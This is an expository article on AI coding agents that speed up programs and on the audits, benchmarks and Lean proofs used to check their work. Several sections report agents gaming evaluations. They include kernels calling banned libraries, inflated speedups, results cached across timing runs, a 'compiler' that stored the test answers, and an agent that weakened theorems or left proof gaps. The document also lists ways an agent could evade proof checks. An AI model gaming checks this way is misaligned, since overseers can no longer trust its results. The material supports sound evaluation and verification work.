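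Refinement supports their reply. The module's handling of NaN is well defined, so a kernel that returns 0 instead has a behavior the source never had. GCC and Clang normally preserve NaN, and the programmer has to choose an option such as `-ffast-math` before they assume that NaN never occurs. The machine-written kernels make the same assumption without the programmer's permission.

But Shah and Shrestha don't fully follow their own rule. Many kernels round extremely small numbers, called subnormals, to zero because this can be faster. In the audit, 238 kernels handled these numbers differently from the module. If the module defines the contract, this difference is a fault at any tolerance, and counting it would raise the 39.5% to 43.7%. Shah and Shrestha left it out because programmers often make this choice deliberately. That is sensible, but it means the module alone did not determine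 the contract.

Their reply is still a good default. Someone who installs a drop-in replacement has no reason to expect NaN to disappear, and may find out only after a long training run has failed. But most of the kernels in the 39.5% failed only because of NaN or infinity, so that figure doesn't estimate how often these kernels give wrong answers on ordinary data.

### Correct results that break the rules

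In *KernelAudit*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) examined validators, the programs that decide whether to accept a machine-written kernel. They ran six validators on 716 kernels from seven collections and compared the decisions with their own audit, which reached a verdict on 569 of the kernels. Depending on the validator, between 51.7% and 66.9% of the kernels it accepted from those 569 failed the audit.

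The main reason for failure was different from that in the earlier result, although this finding appears to confirm it. Li and colleagues required each kernel to do its central computation itself instead of calling a ready-made library routine. In the two largest collections, 52% to 68% of the accepted kernels showed evidence of forbidden library use, while 4% to 10% showed evidence of wrong output.

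The researchers set the ban on libraries themselves, and the prompts behind those two collections had not generally included it. Independent reviewers, who allowed library calls if the kernel declared them, would have rejected an estimated 44% to 52% of the accepted kernels, compared with 56% to 71% for the audit. Library routines took up 99.6% of the GPU's working time in one handwritten kernel. The audit failed this kernel, but both reviewers accepted it because its description said the matrix multiplications were unchanged.

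Whether such a kernel counts as reward hacking depends on what the score was for. A library call defeats the purpose of a benchmark meant to measure how well a model writes kernels, but it does no harm to a company that just wants its program to run faster. Li and colleagues state that their labels do not judge intent, and that a kernel does not fail just because it is optimized for one permitted size.

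The two audits also treat NaN differently. If the module returns NaN or infinity, KernelAudit leaves the comparison undecided, so it never counts a kernel as wrong for replacing those values with ordinary numbers. This probably explains part of why its rates of 4% to 10% are much lower than those Shah and Shrestha report. Comparing such rates requires checking which behavior each audit required.

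Li and colleagues also found faults that nobody would dispute. One kernel, run repeatedly on the same input, returned a correct result the first time and wrong results the second and third times.

### Speedups in larger programs

A kernel usually replaces a single module, and a tester can run the kernel and the original module side by side. An agent that optimizes a whole program may change code that many other parts rely on, and it is harder to tell what the agent should have preserved.

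*PERFOPT-Bench* consists of 12 C programs with deliberately introduced performance problems, about 668,000 lines in total. Seven combinations of a model and agent software worked on each program once. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro, all older than today's best. Hidden tests checked the results. The average verified speedup ranged from 3 to 10 times, depending on the combination.

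Some agents first reported speedups of more than 100 times, and in one case 493 times. An audit traced seven of the 84 results to reward hacking. The researchers then added an explicit ban on shortcuts to the task descriptions and reran these seven cases. One rerun produced no valid result, and the others produced code between 1.0 and 13.1 times as fast as the original, so some of the agents were capable of real optimizations. Most of the seven cases involved GPT-5.5, but the audit does not give a reliable rate of reward hacking for any model because a single expert reviewed only the suspicious results.

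How a benchmark measures time can matter as much as what the instructions forbid. Deng and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to optimize 100 tasks from *SWE-fficiency*, and told it after each attempt how fast the code had become. The timing script ran the same workload many times and averaged the times. The researchers' detector, which is partly a language model, classified 18 of the agent's best patches as reward hacking. Fourteen of those kept results or other data from one repetition to the next. When the researchers timed only the first run, the number classified as reward hacking fell to 3.

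Storing results for reuse is a common optimization. If a website's users often request the same report, keeping a copy is a sensible specialization to a known workload. If only the benchmark requests the same report twice, the copy helps no users, and storing it is reward hacking. If the data can change between requests, the agent may have made a mistake, because some users will get an outdated report. The code could be the same in all three cases, so a reviewer cannot classify it without knowing how people use the program.

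Deng and colleagues also measured how often a patch passed the benchmarks' correctness tests. They used the same 100 tasks and another benchmark, GSO, which has 102 tasks and hidden tests. GPT-5.1 and the even weaker Kimi-K2 are both well behind current models:

| Model and agent software | Patches that passed on GSO | Patches that passed on *SWE-fficiency* tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with OpenHands, a general-purpose agent | 88% | 82% |
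| GPT-5.1 with PerfAgent | 96% | 90% |
| Kimi-K2 with OpenHands | 65% | 74% |
| Kimi-K2 with PerfAgent | 89% | 87% |

In a separate experiment, GPT-5.1 worked in a loop that reported only running times. Adding PerfAgent's feedback from failed tests raised the share of passing patches from 91% to 96% on GSO and from 80% to 93% on the other tasks. Agents can evidently repair many of their mistakes once a test reveals them. Mistakes that no test reveals remain, and this experiment could not count them.

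In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much the tests an agent sees overstate the quality of its work. In the 30 tasks, agents build a program from scratch, from a small JSON parser to an operating system kernel, rather than speed up existing code. They receive a specification and tests for individual features, while hidden tests combine the same features. The main agents were Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, both since superseded, and the researchers also tested several cheaper models.

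Nearly all agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did far worse on the hidden ones. With Claude Code, pass rates were 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests. In one database program, selecting, joining and grouping data each worked separately, but a query that combined them failed because the grouping code didn't handle columns that came from a join. The program passed all of its visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones.

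Zhao and colleagues call this whole difference reward hacking, but they found that deliberate exploits were rare. In the most extreme case, an agent asked to write a C compiler instead produced a program that stored the answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. The search software selected it over an earlier, genuine compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, because the fake had a higher score. Most of the other failures look more like the database, which the agent tried to build properly but did not finish.

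Adding visible tests did not always help. When the researchers added tests that combined features, the difference fell from 35 points to 9 for the database task but grew by 25 points for the C compiler. Stronger models had smaller differences on average, but none eliminated the difference.

### Newer models on the same problem

*FrontierRefactor* tests newer models than the other studies, although some of those models had successors by December 2026. Its 60 tasks range from short routines to whole repositories in seven programming languages. In half of the tasks, the agent has to speed up existing code, and in the other half it has to rewrite the code in a different language, such as Rust or Go. The agent can't see the tests or workloads used to score it.

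Wang and colleagues ran each model three times on every task, 1,080 runs in total. A run counted as preserving behavior only if the new program matched the old one on every check, including error messages and exit codes:

| Model | Runs that preserved behavior | Runs that also made the program measurably faster |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 80.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.4% | 30.6% |
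| Claude Opus 5 | 78.9% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.0% | 25.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 64.4% | 26.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 26.1% |

Across all models, 28% of the runs changed the code's behavior in a way that the checks could detect. Agents preserved behavior 86.5% of the time when they edited existing code, but only 32.6% of the time when they rewrote whole packages in another language. The new language may handle numbers, errors or text differently, so the agent has to reproduce many details that the old language supplied automatically.

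Of the 774 runs that preserved the program's behavior, 208 made it slower and 237 made no measurable difference to its speed. Some agents had relied on misleading measurements of their own. GPT-6 Astra once tested a change on a small example held in memory and measured a speedup of about 100 times. On the real workload, which also had to read and write files, the gain was 15%, too little to distinguish from random variation.

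Wang and colleagues found no violations of their rules against tampering with the measurements in their 1,080 runs, compared with the seven cases in *PERFOPT-Bench*. Newer models may cheat less, but they also had less to exploit because they could not see the workloads. The check for violations relied partly on an automatic search for forbidden code, which may have missed some.

The results do not show whether newer models make fewer mistakes. The studies used different tasks and different definitions of a correct result, so GPT-6 Astra's 79.4% here and GPT-5.1's 88% on GSO are not comparable. Even fairly recent models broke something in at least a fifth of their attempts, though the tasks were chosen to be demanding and the models could not see the checks.

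### Agents that write compiler optimizations

All of these studies needed their own definition of the behavior a faster program must preserve. When an agent adds an optimization to LLVM, that definition already exists, because the optimized code must refine the original. *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used this requirement to test agents on 19 improvements that LLVM's developers had recently made. The agents received the original request for each improvement but not the developers' solution.

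The improvements are small rewrite rules. One request concerned the expression `4 >> x`, which shifts the binary digits of 4 to the right by `x` places. The last digit of the result is 1 exactly when `x` is 2, so if a program uses only that digit, the compiler can replace the shift with the comparison `x == 2`. The developers' solution covered every power of two and a related group of numbers, but one agent's solution covered only some of these cases. The most common weakness was covering too few cases. This makes an optimization less useful, but it can't break a program.

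To find the dangerous errors, Xu and colleagues generated up to 1,000 variations of the test programs for each task. They used Alive2 to check whether the optimized versions were correct, and another tool to estimate whether they were slower than before. Each model attempted every task three times. All four models are older than today's best:

| Model | Patches with no incorrect or slower result | Tasks with at least one incorrect rewrite |
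|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68% | 0 of 19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 5 of 19 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54% | 7 of 19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47% | 4 of 19 |

The developers' own patches sometimes made code slower, but Alive2 found no incorrect rewrites in them.

Several of the agents' errors involved the flags that LLVM uses to record what it may assume. For example, the flag `samesign` on a comparison means that both numbers have the same sign. The result is then the same whether the numbers are treated as signed or unsigned, so the compiler may switch between the two. A rule that doesn't check for the flag also switches comparisons where the signs differ. This would change the result of comparing −1 with 1, because −1 is less than 1 as a signed number, but its binary digits represent the largest possible value when read as an unsigned number.

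A few patches made the compiler run forever, because the agent's new rule and an existing one kept undoing each other's work.

Some correct patches failed LLVM's own tests, which check the output against an expected text. In one case, a program added eight copies of a one-bit number. The result is always 0, because one-bit arithmetic keeps only the last binary digit of the sum. Several agents' patches reduced the whole program to `0` but failed because the test's expected text was a longer calculation. Xu and colleagues proposed a change that makes LLVM produce the shorter version, and LLVM's developers accepted it.

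## Requiring agents to prove that faster code is equivalent

Xu and colleagues used Alive2 to count the errors in patches that agents had already finished. Alive2 can also check a language model's faster version of some code before it is added to the program. The new version is accepted only if Alive2 confirms that it refines the original, so nobody has to trust the model. The amount of speedup kept depends on how often Alive2 can reach a conclusive result.

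### Automatic checkers as gates

Taneja, Laird and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Vectorizer*, tried this with GPT-4, which is long out of date. They asked it to vectorize 149 short C loops, which means rewriting each loop so that one instruction processes several array elements at once, in this case eight. They first ran each original and its rewrite on random arrays and compared the results. Given up to 100 attempts per loop, GPT-4 found a version that passed this test for 125 of the 149. Alive2 then examined those 125:

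| Alive2's verdict | Loops |
|---|---|
| Correct, within Alive2's limits | 57 |
| Wrong | 37 |
| No answer | 31 |

So about 30% of the rewrites that had passed the random test were wrong. One of them came from a loop that, slightly simplified, looks like this:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    if (b[i] > 0)
        a[i] = b[i] + d[i] * e[i];
    else
        a[i] = c[i] + d[i] * e[i];
}
```

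GPT-4's version reads eight elements of `c` every time, computes both sums and then picks one for each position. The original code never reads `c` if every number in `b` is positive, so a caller could pass a `c` that is too short. GPT-4's version would then read past the end of `c`. A test that always supplies full-length arrays cannot detect this.

To get even 57 confirmations, Taneja and colleagues had to simplify the problem for Alive2. They assumed that the number of iterations was a multiple of eight, compared only one iteration of the vectorized loop with the matching iterations of the source, and placed the arrays in separate regions of memory so that they could not overlap. The last assumption can matter to callers. If a loop computes `a[i] = b[i] + 1` and `b` starts one element before `a` in memory, each iteration reads the number that the previous one wrote. The vectorized version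 reads eight old numbers before it writes anything, so it gives different results.

Alive2 correctly reported overlapping arrays as a counterexample, and the researchers ruled it out by assuming that the arrays never overlap. A C programmer can promise this with `restrict`, but the programmers who wrote these loops had not. The confirmed rewrites are therefore safe only for callers that never pass overlapping arrays.

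Another way to get more verdicts is to train the model to write code that the checker can handle. *LLM-VeriOpt* (Fang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) did this by making Alive2's verdict part of the reward when training a small, 3-billion-parameter model. The model makes small local rewrites of LLVM IR, like those in LLVM's `instcombine` pass. On 4,386 test functions, Alive2 confirmed 89.9% of the model's outputs and found 5.4% to be wrong. Another 3.0% were not valid code, and Alive2 reached no verdict on 1.5%. Whenever Alive2 does not confirm a rewrite, the system keeps the original code.

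Before this training, Alive2 confirmed 73.2% of the model's outputs, but most of those were unchanged copies of the input. Only 16.4% of all outputs were both correct and different from the input. After training, fewer than 2% of its outputs were copies.

The low share of missing answers is weak evidence about ordinary programs, because Fang and colleagues built both their training and test sets from functions that Alive2 could check, leaving out those on which it ran out of time. On the five real programs that Lopes and colleagues tried, Alive2 gave no answer for nearly 80% of changes.

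A more lenient gate can recover some of the lost speed, but it also lets wrong code through. T-LLM, another 2026 system, combines a language-model judge with CBMC, a tool that examines all runs of a program up to a fixed length. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) cites a false-acceptance rate of 33.8% for T-LLM. Falling back to the original code protects users only when the gate rejects a bad rewrite.

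### Letting a model write the proof

Alive2 has to find every proof itself. In 1999, Rinard proposed that whoever makes the rewrite also supply the evidence, which a simple checker then confirms. Language models now write proofs well enough to make this practical. Most recent work uses Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so a program and a proof about it can be in the same file. A small component of Lean, called the kernel, checks every step of the proof.

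*LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied this to LLVM's rewrites. Their tool, Trivet, takes a source and a target, generates the theorem that the target refines the source, and automatically proves the routine cases, such as inputs on which the source has undefined behavior. GPT-5.5 tries to prove the rest while also looking for a counterexample. Trivet stops when Lean's kernel accepts either a proof or a refutation. On 148 rewrites, half of them wrong, it settled all but one.

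One of the rewrites replaces `(x / y) * y <= x` with true, where both variables are unsigned 32-bit integers. For example, 17 / 5 rounds down to 3, and 3 × 5 is 15, which is at most 17. Trivet needed less than six minutes, while Alive2 had no answer after two hours because its solver breaks multiplication and division into operations on single bits, which obscures their algebraic structure.

Alive2, however, has the advantage on simple rewrites. It took less than a second for each of the 15 easiest valid ones, while Trivet typically took almost eight minutes.

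Proofs can also handle loops without unrolling them. Suppose a source divides `x` by `b` through repeated subtraction, counting the rounds in `q`, and the target uses a single division. For 17 divided by 5, the source goes through these states:

| `x` | `q` | Subtractions still to come | `q` plus subtractions to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

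The last column never changes, because each round adds one to `q` and leaves one fewer subtraction to do. When no subtractions remain, `q` must equal the quotient. This argument holds for any number of rounds, whereas Alive2 would check only the rounds it had unrolled. The model has to find the quantity that stays the same, called a loop invariant, and prove that it never changes.

Trivet does not yet cover memory or floating-point numbers. It accepts only loops of one simple shape, and the rewritten code must replace them with loop-free code. Liao and colleagues deliberately included rewrites that are hard for Alive2, so their results do not estimate how well either tool would do on ordinary code.

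### A faster function and a proof that it is equal

Trivet checks rewrites that somebody else has made. Ye and colleagues ask one agent for both halves. Given a function *f*, the agent must write a faster function *f*′ and a proof in Lean that

for every input *x*, *f*(*x*) = *f*′(*x*).

The existing function is the reference program, so nobody has to write a separate specification. In Lean, such a function returns exactly one result for each input, so requiring refinement is the same as requiring equality. An agent could not have delivered the faster `top_customers` under this rule, because the two versions return different results for some inputs.

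The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, 189 short functions from the Verina benchmark, which were written to be correct rather than fast. The agent produced a faster function with a valid proof for 156 of them, including 21 on its second try.

Most of the gains were small. The median speedup over all 189 functions was 1.117 times, and the geometric mean, the usual average for ratios, was 1.851 times. A few very large improvements pull the mean up. The largest made a function about 128,000 times as fast by replacing a loop that adds up a series of numbers with a formula for the sum. Only 38 functions became more than twice as fast, and 85 of the 156 gained 25% or less.

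Gains that small are hard to measure. Ye and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two identical programs appeared to differ in speed by a factor of 1.12 on average. They timed each pair of functions nine times in alternating order to reduce this problem, but some of the smallest improvements may still be noise.

### The longest increasing subsequence

One of the 189 functions finds the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list, meaning the most numbers one can pick from left to right so that each is larger than the one before. For 2, 5, 3, 4 the answer is 3, because one can pick 2, 3 and 4. Translated from Lean into Python, the reference program works like this:

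```python
def longest(numbers, last=None):
    if not numbers:
        return 0
    first, rest = numbers[0], numbers[1:]
    skip = longest(rest, last)
    if last is None or last < first:
        return max(skip, 1 + longest(rest, first))
    return skip
```

For each number, the code tries skipping it and, if the number is larger than the last one picked, also tries taking it. If the whole list is increasing, both options are always open, so each additional number doubles the work. Such a list of 20 numbers leads to about a million combinations.

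The agent's version starts at the end of the list and fills in a table. For each number, it records the length of the longest increasing subsequence that begins there:

```python
def longest_fast(numbers):
    table = []
    for number in reversed(numbers):
        table.append((number, 1 + best(table, number)))
    return best(table, None)

def best(table, last):
    return max((length for number, length in table
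                if last is None or last < number), default=0)
```

For 2, 5, 3, 4, the new function first records 1 for the 4. The 3 can come before the 4, so it gets 2. Nothing after the 5 is larger, so it gets 1. The 2 can come before any of the others, and the longest continuation starts at the 3, so the 2 gets 3, which is the answer. For 20 numbers, this takes about 200 steps. On the benchmark's 261 test lists, the new function was almost 4,500 times as fast.

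The difficulty for the proof is that the two functions organize their work differently. The reference keeps track of the last number it picked, while the table has one entry for each position. The agent connected them with a stronger claim than the one it had to prove: for every list and every possible value of `last`, looking up `last` in the table gives the same result as calling the reference with `last`. The proof then goes by induction on the length of the list:

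1. **Empty list.** Both functions return 0.
2. **The first number can be taken.** The reference returns the larger of two results, one from skipping the number and one from taking it. The table lookup takes the larger of the remaining entries' result and the new entry, which is 1 plus a lookup in the rest of the table. By the induction hypothesis, both lookups in the shorter table agree with the reference.
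3. **The first number is too small.** Both functions ignore it, and the results agree by the same hypothesis.

The original question is the special case where nothing has come before, so `last` is `None`. Proving only that case would not have worked, because after taking the number 2, the reference continues with `last` set to 2, and a hypothesis about `None` does not apply there.

When an agent fails to complete a proof, it cannot tell from the failure whether its function is wrong or its argument is incomplete. It has to decide whether to keep working on the proof, try another rewrite, or settle for a slower function that is easier to prove correct.

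### Keeping the agent away from the reference

A proof is worthless if the agent can change what it has to prove. Ye and colleagues therefore copy the agent's work into a fresh version of the repository and apply several checks:

| Requirement | What an agent could do without it |
|---|---|
| All existing definitions stay the same, byte for byte | Change the reference so that it matches a wrong replacement |
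| The proof uses only three standard axioms of Lean | Declare the two functions equal as a new axiom, or write `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean accepts in place of a proof |
| The program runs the same definition that the theorem covers | Prove a theorem about one function and run another |
| Lean's kernel checks every step | Settle a step by running compiled code, so that the proof also depends on the compiler |

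They also reject any attempt to redefine what equality means for a type of data.

Because these checks require a proof, showing the agent the timing inputs can affect which cases it makes fast but not whether the function is correct. If the code only had to pass tests, an agent that had seen the inputs could store the right answers and return wrong results for everything else. The researchers still kept the timing inputs hidden, because an agent could tune its code to the benchmark without making it faster on real data.

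### From functions to whole applications

Few everyday applications are written in Lean, so Ye and colleagues used their agent system, Aqueduct, to port programs from C, C++, Go and Rust. Three agents each write a port using a different strategy, and other agents design tests that compare the ports with the original. The system then picks the best port and has agents repair it. The researchers ported 40 programs this way and used 17 of the ports in the optimization experiment.

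The optimizing agent chose which functions to rewrite. It delivered 92 rewrites with proofs, all faster than the ported functions they replaced, with a geometric mean speedup of 1.864 times. Many removed work that was plainly unnecessary. For example, Cheat, a command-line tool for looking up cheat sheets, cleaned up the same search tags for every sheet, and the agent moved this step before the loop.

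Another function in Cheat merges lists of sheets, keeping only the last sheet with each title. The original searched its whole result before adding each sheet. The agent's version goes through the sheets backward and records which titles have already appeared. A programmer making this change could easily keep the wrong sheet or alter the order, and the proof rules out both errors.

The applications as a whole gained much less. The researchers timed three typical uses of each application, 51 in total, and 47 became faster. The average speedup was 1.12 times. One would expect this when a program spends most of its time outside the optimized functions. If a function accounts for a fifth of the running time and becomes twice as fast, the program still needs 90% of its original time.

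The optimized ports were still much slower than the programs people actually use. They ran at about 0.15 times the speed of the originals and were faster in only 3 of the 51 cases. Before optimization, the ports had run at 0.13 times the original speed, so the rewrites recovered little of the speed lost in the move to Lean.

The ports also do not behave exactly like the originals. Across all 40 programs, they passed 87.68% of the hidden tests that the originals passed. The port of 7-Zip, a program for compressed files, passed only 63%. The proofs show that each optimized function is equivalent to its Lean port, but only tests compare the port with the original. If the port mishandles a rare option, an optimized version proved equivalent to it will mishandle that option in the same way.

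The agents were also limited to functions that perform no input or output, because Lean's logic does not define what happens when a program reads a file or contacts a server. Leroy's traces were designed for such effects. Ye and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which the program is treated as a function from the responses it receives to the requests it makes, but they have not yet tried it.

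They also propose a way to avoid the slow ports. An existing tool, Aeneas, translates part of Rust into Lean. An agent could speed up a Rust function, translate both versions, and prove the translations equal. Users would then run the fast Rust code, but this would require trusting Aeneas to translate correctly.

### A verified gate inside a compiler

An optimizer that can produce certificates automatically does not have to prove equivalence from scratch for every program. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (Rinard, 2026) describes Axon, a compiler that works this way. Axon translates a small language inspired by Fortran into ARM machine instructions. Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, wrote the whole compiler in 34 days under Rinard's supervision, and also wrote the proofs.

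Axon has full correctness proofs for the two steps that translate the program into simpler code and then into assembly. The optimizations between those steps have no such proofs. Each one produces a certificate instead, and the compiler discards the optimization if a checker rejects the certificate. The agent proved that any optimization the checker accepts is correct.

Since the compiler can always continue with unoptimized code, it never has to refuse a valid program. Axon therefore has all three guarantees that users of a verified compiler might hope for: the machine code refines the source; the machine code can only halt normally, end in a division by zero or an out-of-bounds error, or run forever; and the compiler produces machine code for every well-formed program.

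An early version of one optimization shows what the gate makes possible. It moved constants out of loops, assuming that a variable set to a constant inside a loop has that value throughout the loop. This is not always true. Suppose a loop sets `t` to 3 and adds it to one total, then sets `t` to 5 and adds it to another. If the optimization treated `t` as 3 everywhere, the second total would be wrong.

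The checker rejected the certificate for a loop of this kind, so no program could end up with the wrong total. When a loop gives each variable only one constant, the assumption is true, the checker accepts the certificate and the program gets faster. The pass was therefore safe to deploy even though it was unsound. Rinard had argued in 1999 that certificates would allow this kind of speculative optimization.

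The gate also means that changes take little work. The agent suggested a new rule for deciding which values stay in the processor's registers, which took a few minutes to write and made some programs up to 1.85 times as fast. Nobody had to update a proof or read the code, because the checker had not changed. The checker is about 1,000 lines long, and its correctness proof is more than 4,500.

The main drawback is longer compile time. Compiling the largest of 24 standard numerical benchmarks with optimization took 103 seconds, compared with about one second without optimization and a fraction of a second for GNU Fortran. For the simpler optimizations, checking certificates accounted for 90% or more of the added time. Across the 24 benchmarks, the optimized programs took a little more than twice as long to run as those from GNU Fortran at a high optimization level.

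The effort of writing proofs, however, has fallen sharply. Rinard notes that the first version of CompCert took about two person-years and was 38,000 lines long, nearly the same length as Axon. The comparison is biased in Axon's favor, because C is a far more complicated language and the agent had probably seen CompCert in its training data. Even so, most of the 34 days went into the agent's search for proofs, not human work.

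Ye and colleagues note that agents have produced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and a verified library for DEFLATE, a common compression format. The library's proof compares the code with a written specification rather than with an earlier version, so somebody had to supply that specification first.

### What people still have to trust

Lean's kernel confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the theorem is the one people wanted or that the definitions match the real world. A proof therefore lets people trust the kernel, the theorem statement and the definitions instead of the optimizer's code, which leaves them less to trust.

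The theorem itself is part of this trusted base. Axon's agent wrote the theorem statements as well as the proofs, and when a proof became difficult, it often weakened the theorem's conclusion, added assumptions, or left a gap marked `sorry` and explained why that was acceptable. Lean reports the gap, but it accepts a complete proof of a weaker theorem, so only someone who reads the statement will notice the change. Ye and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the statement, *f* = *f*′, before the agent starts.

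It also wrote the definitions of the source language and the machine, which take up about 700 lines. About 1,200 more lines are unverified code that reads the program text and writes out the assembly. Rinard looked through these parts and found them broadly plausible but did not audit them rigorously. Reading these 1,900 lines carefully is now the most important part of the review, and it is much less work than reading all 38,000.

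Careful reading may not catch every error, because some are omissions. ARM processors have a register called x18, which macOS reserves. Axon's definition of the machine describes the hardware, where x18 is a register like any other, so the compiler stored values in it. No line of the definition was false, and a correctness proof could easily have succeeded. An ordinary test exposed the mistake when a compiled program gave a different result from a reference version. The compiler now checks that it does not use the register.

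Axon's definition also contains a known error. ARM processors have an instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds a third, rounding only once at the end. Axon's definition rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and computes 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. The exact product is 1.0201. Rounding it to 1.02 before subtracting gives 0, while rounding only at the end gives 0.0001. Axon's theorem guarantees that source and target agree, but their last digits may still differ on a real processor.

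The proofs by Ye and colleagues assume that Lean's compiler, standard library and runtime system execute the functions as the logic describes them. They also require the new function to match the reference program, including any bugs it contains.

The theorem *f* = *f*′ covers the value a function returns but not its memory use or running time, which may be the most important gap for someone who wants faster code. One of the proved rewrites finds the value that fills more than half of a list. The reference counts everything before it returns, while the agent's version returns as soon as one count passes the halfway mark, which made it 3.74 times as fast. This is a good optimization for a list of votes. But if an agent sped up a password comparison in the same way, by stopping at the first mismatch, Lean would accept the proof even though the running time would now leak the password.

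## Specifying what an optimizing agent must preserve

Requiring equality with the reference program is easy to specify, but it rarely matches what people need, because it allows some harmful changes and forbids others that nobody would notice. Whoever hands a program to an agent has to decide case by case which kinds of changes are acceptable. The C standard covers most of these cases for compilers, so its rules make a useful checklist.

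### The parts of a specification

Let *f* be the reference program, *f*′ its faster replacement and *x* an input. Where equality is too strict, Ye and colleagues suggest a weaker relation *R* that fits the codebase. A precondition *P* describes the inputs that the replacement has to handle. The requirement is then:

for every input *x*, if *P*(*x*) holds, then *R*(*f*(*x*), *f*′(*x*)) holds.

Here *f*(*x*) stands for everything the chosen observers can see, including errors and printed output. If *f* can produce several results for one input, each result of *f*′ for that input must be related to at least one of them. When the relation is equality, this condition is called refinement.

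The formula leaves some questions open. A usable specification also has to state who the observers are, what the agent may assume about the rest of the system, what it should do about behavior that nobody mentioned, and what happens if nobody can confirm that a rewrite is correct. The table compares a C compiler's answers with a specification the shop could write for `top_customers`:

| Part | C compiler | `top_customers` |
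|---|---|---|
| Reference program | The source program, as the C standard defines it | The version now in use, on the shop's current version of Python |
| Observers | Anyone who sees the program's files, interactive devices or volatile objects | The marketing team, the accountant and the nightly billing job |
| Relation | Refinement | The same customers and totals in the same order, to the last digit; where the reference raises an error, the replacement raises one of the same type |
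| Precondition | The run contains no undefined behavior | `orders` is a list, and some orders may lack an amount |
| Assumptions | Promises such as `restrict` and options such as `-ffast-math` | No other code changes the list during the call, and the computer has 16 GB of memory |
| Silence | Anything the standard doesn't list as observable may change | Do what the reference does, and ask before changing it |
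| Fallback | Leave the code as it was | Keep the reference program |

The two columns differ most on behavior that isn't listed. Compiler writers and C programmers have had decades to learn what is on the standard's list. The shop may have spent an afternoon looking for observers, and it has probably missed some. So if the agent finds a speedup that changes unlisted behavior, it should describe the change and ask whether to make it.

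The precondition covers the input, and the assumptions cover the environment the code runs in. If either is false, the specification guarantees nothing, just as C guarantees nothing about a program that breaks a `restrict` promise. Someone therefore has to be able to vouch for each one. For example, the shop can check that `orders` is always a list by looking at every call to the function.

A relation between *f*(*x*) and *f*′(*x*) can't express every requirement. For example, a constant-time rule concerns pairs of runs of the new program, so it must be specified separately.

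Ye and colleagues warn that any relation weaker than equality is only a partial specification. If the relation is too loose, a rewrite can drop behavior that callers rely on. They recommend deriving the relation from what callers observe, although this is difficult.

### Why a tolerance on totals is not enough

Suppose the accountant agrees to ignore differences of up to a tenth of a cent. The shop relaxes the relation so that each total must be within 0.001 of the original, and the list must run from largest total to smallest, with tied customers in order of first purchase. This rules out the reversed ties in the agent's first version and seems to let the agent group the additions in any way.

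Now Ben places an order of 0.60, and afterward Ana places orders of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30:

| Order of Ana's additions | Ana's total | Ben's total | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 0.6000000000000001 | 0.6 | Ana, Ben |
| 0.20 + 0.30 first | 0.6 | 0.6 | Ben, Ana |

The regrouped version meets every condition of the relaxed relation. Its totals are well within the tolerance, and Ben correctly comes first because he and Ana are tied. Yet the ranking has changed, because the source's rounding error had put Ana first. If the two are competing for hundredth place on the marketing team's list, Ben now gets the letter instead of Ana.

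If two functions always return equal results, everything callers compute from those results stays the same too. This isn't guaranteed if the results only match within a tolerance. For example, if a caller offers a discount from 50.00 upward, a difference in the last digit can change whether it offers the discount.

Tolerances also add up. If ten agents rewrite the function one after another, and each compares its version only with the one before, a total can drift by a whole cent. Refinement doesn't have this problem, so compiler writers can check one pass at a time. With a tolerance, every new version has to be compared with the original program. The tolerance can be small, though. Shah and Shrestha calculated theirs from how rounding errors accumulate, so it grows only with the square root of the number of additions.

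One solution is for the agent to split the orders by customer instead of by position in the list, so that one process adds up all of Ana's orders in the sequence they arrived. Every digit of the totals then stays the same, and the function still uses several processors. To break ties correctly, the last step also needs a record of when each customer first bought something.

Alternatively, the shop could explicitly allow two customers to swap places when their original totals differ by no more than 0.002. The marketing team would have to accept that a swap may change who comes hundredth.

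The shop could instead store amounts as whole cents. Whole numbers need no rounding, so the grouping of the additions no longer matters. But Ana's total changes from 0.6000000000000001 to 0.6, so the shop has to approve the new version as a change in behavior. The new version can then serve as the reference program, and the agent may regroup the additions.

### Running the fast version only when it is safe

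The agent's first version was wrong on some inputs, but it can still be useful. If all amounts are whole dollars, floating-point addition is exact until the numbers reach 2⁵³, or about 9 quadrillion. Once the agent fixes the order of ties, its version matches the reference exactly on such inputs.

Ye and colleagues describe how to use a specialized function *g* like this one without restricting callers. The agent writes a condition *P* that the program can test, and proves that *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) whenever *P*(*x*) holds. It then combines the two functions into a guarded replacement:

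*h*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) if *P*(*x*) holds, and *f*(*x*) otherwise.

In the first case *h* equals *f* because of the proof, and in the second it simply runs *f*. So *h* = *f* for every input. For the shop, it looks like this:

```python
def top_customers(orders):
    if all_whole_dollars(orders):
        return fast(orders)
    return original(orders)
```

If an order has no amount, the test fails, the original function runs, and the billing job gets its error.

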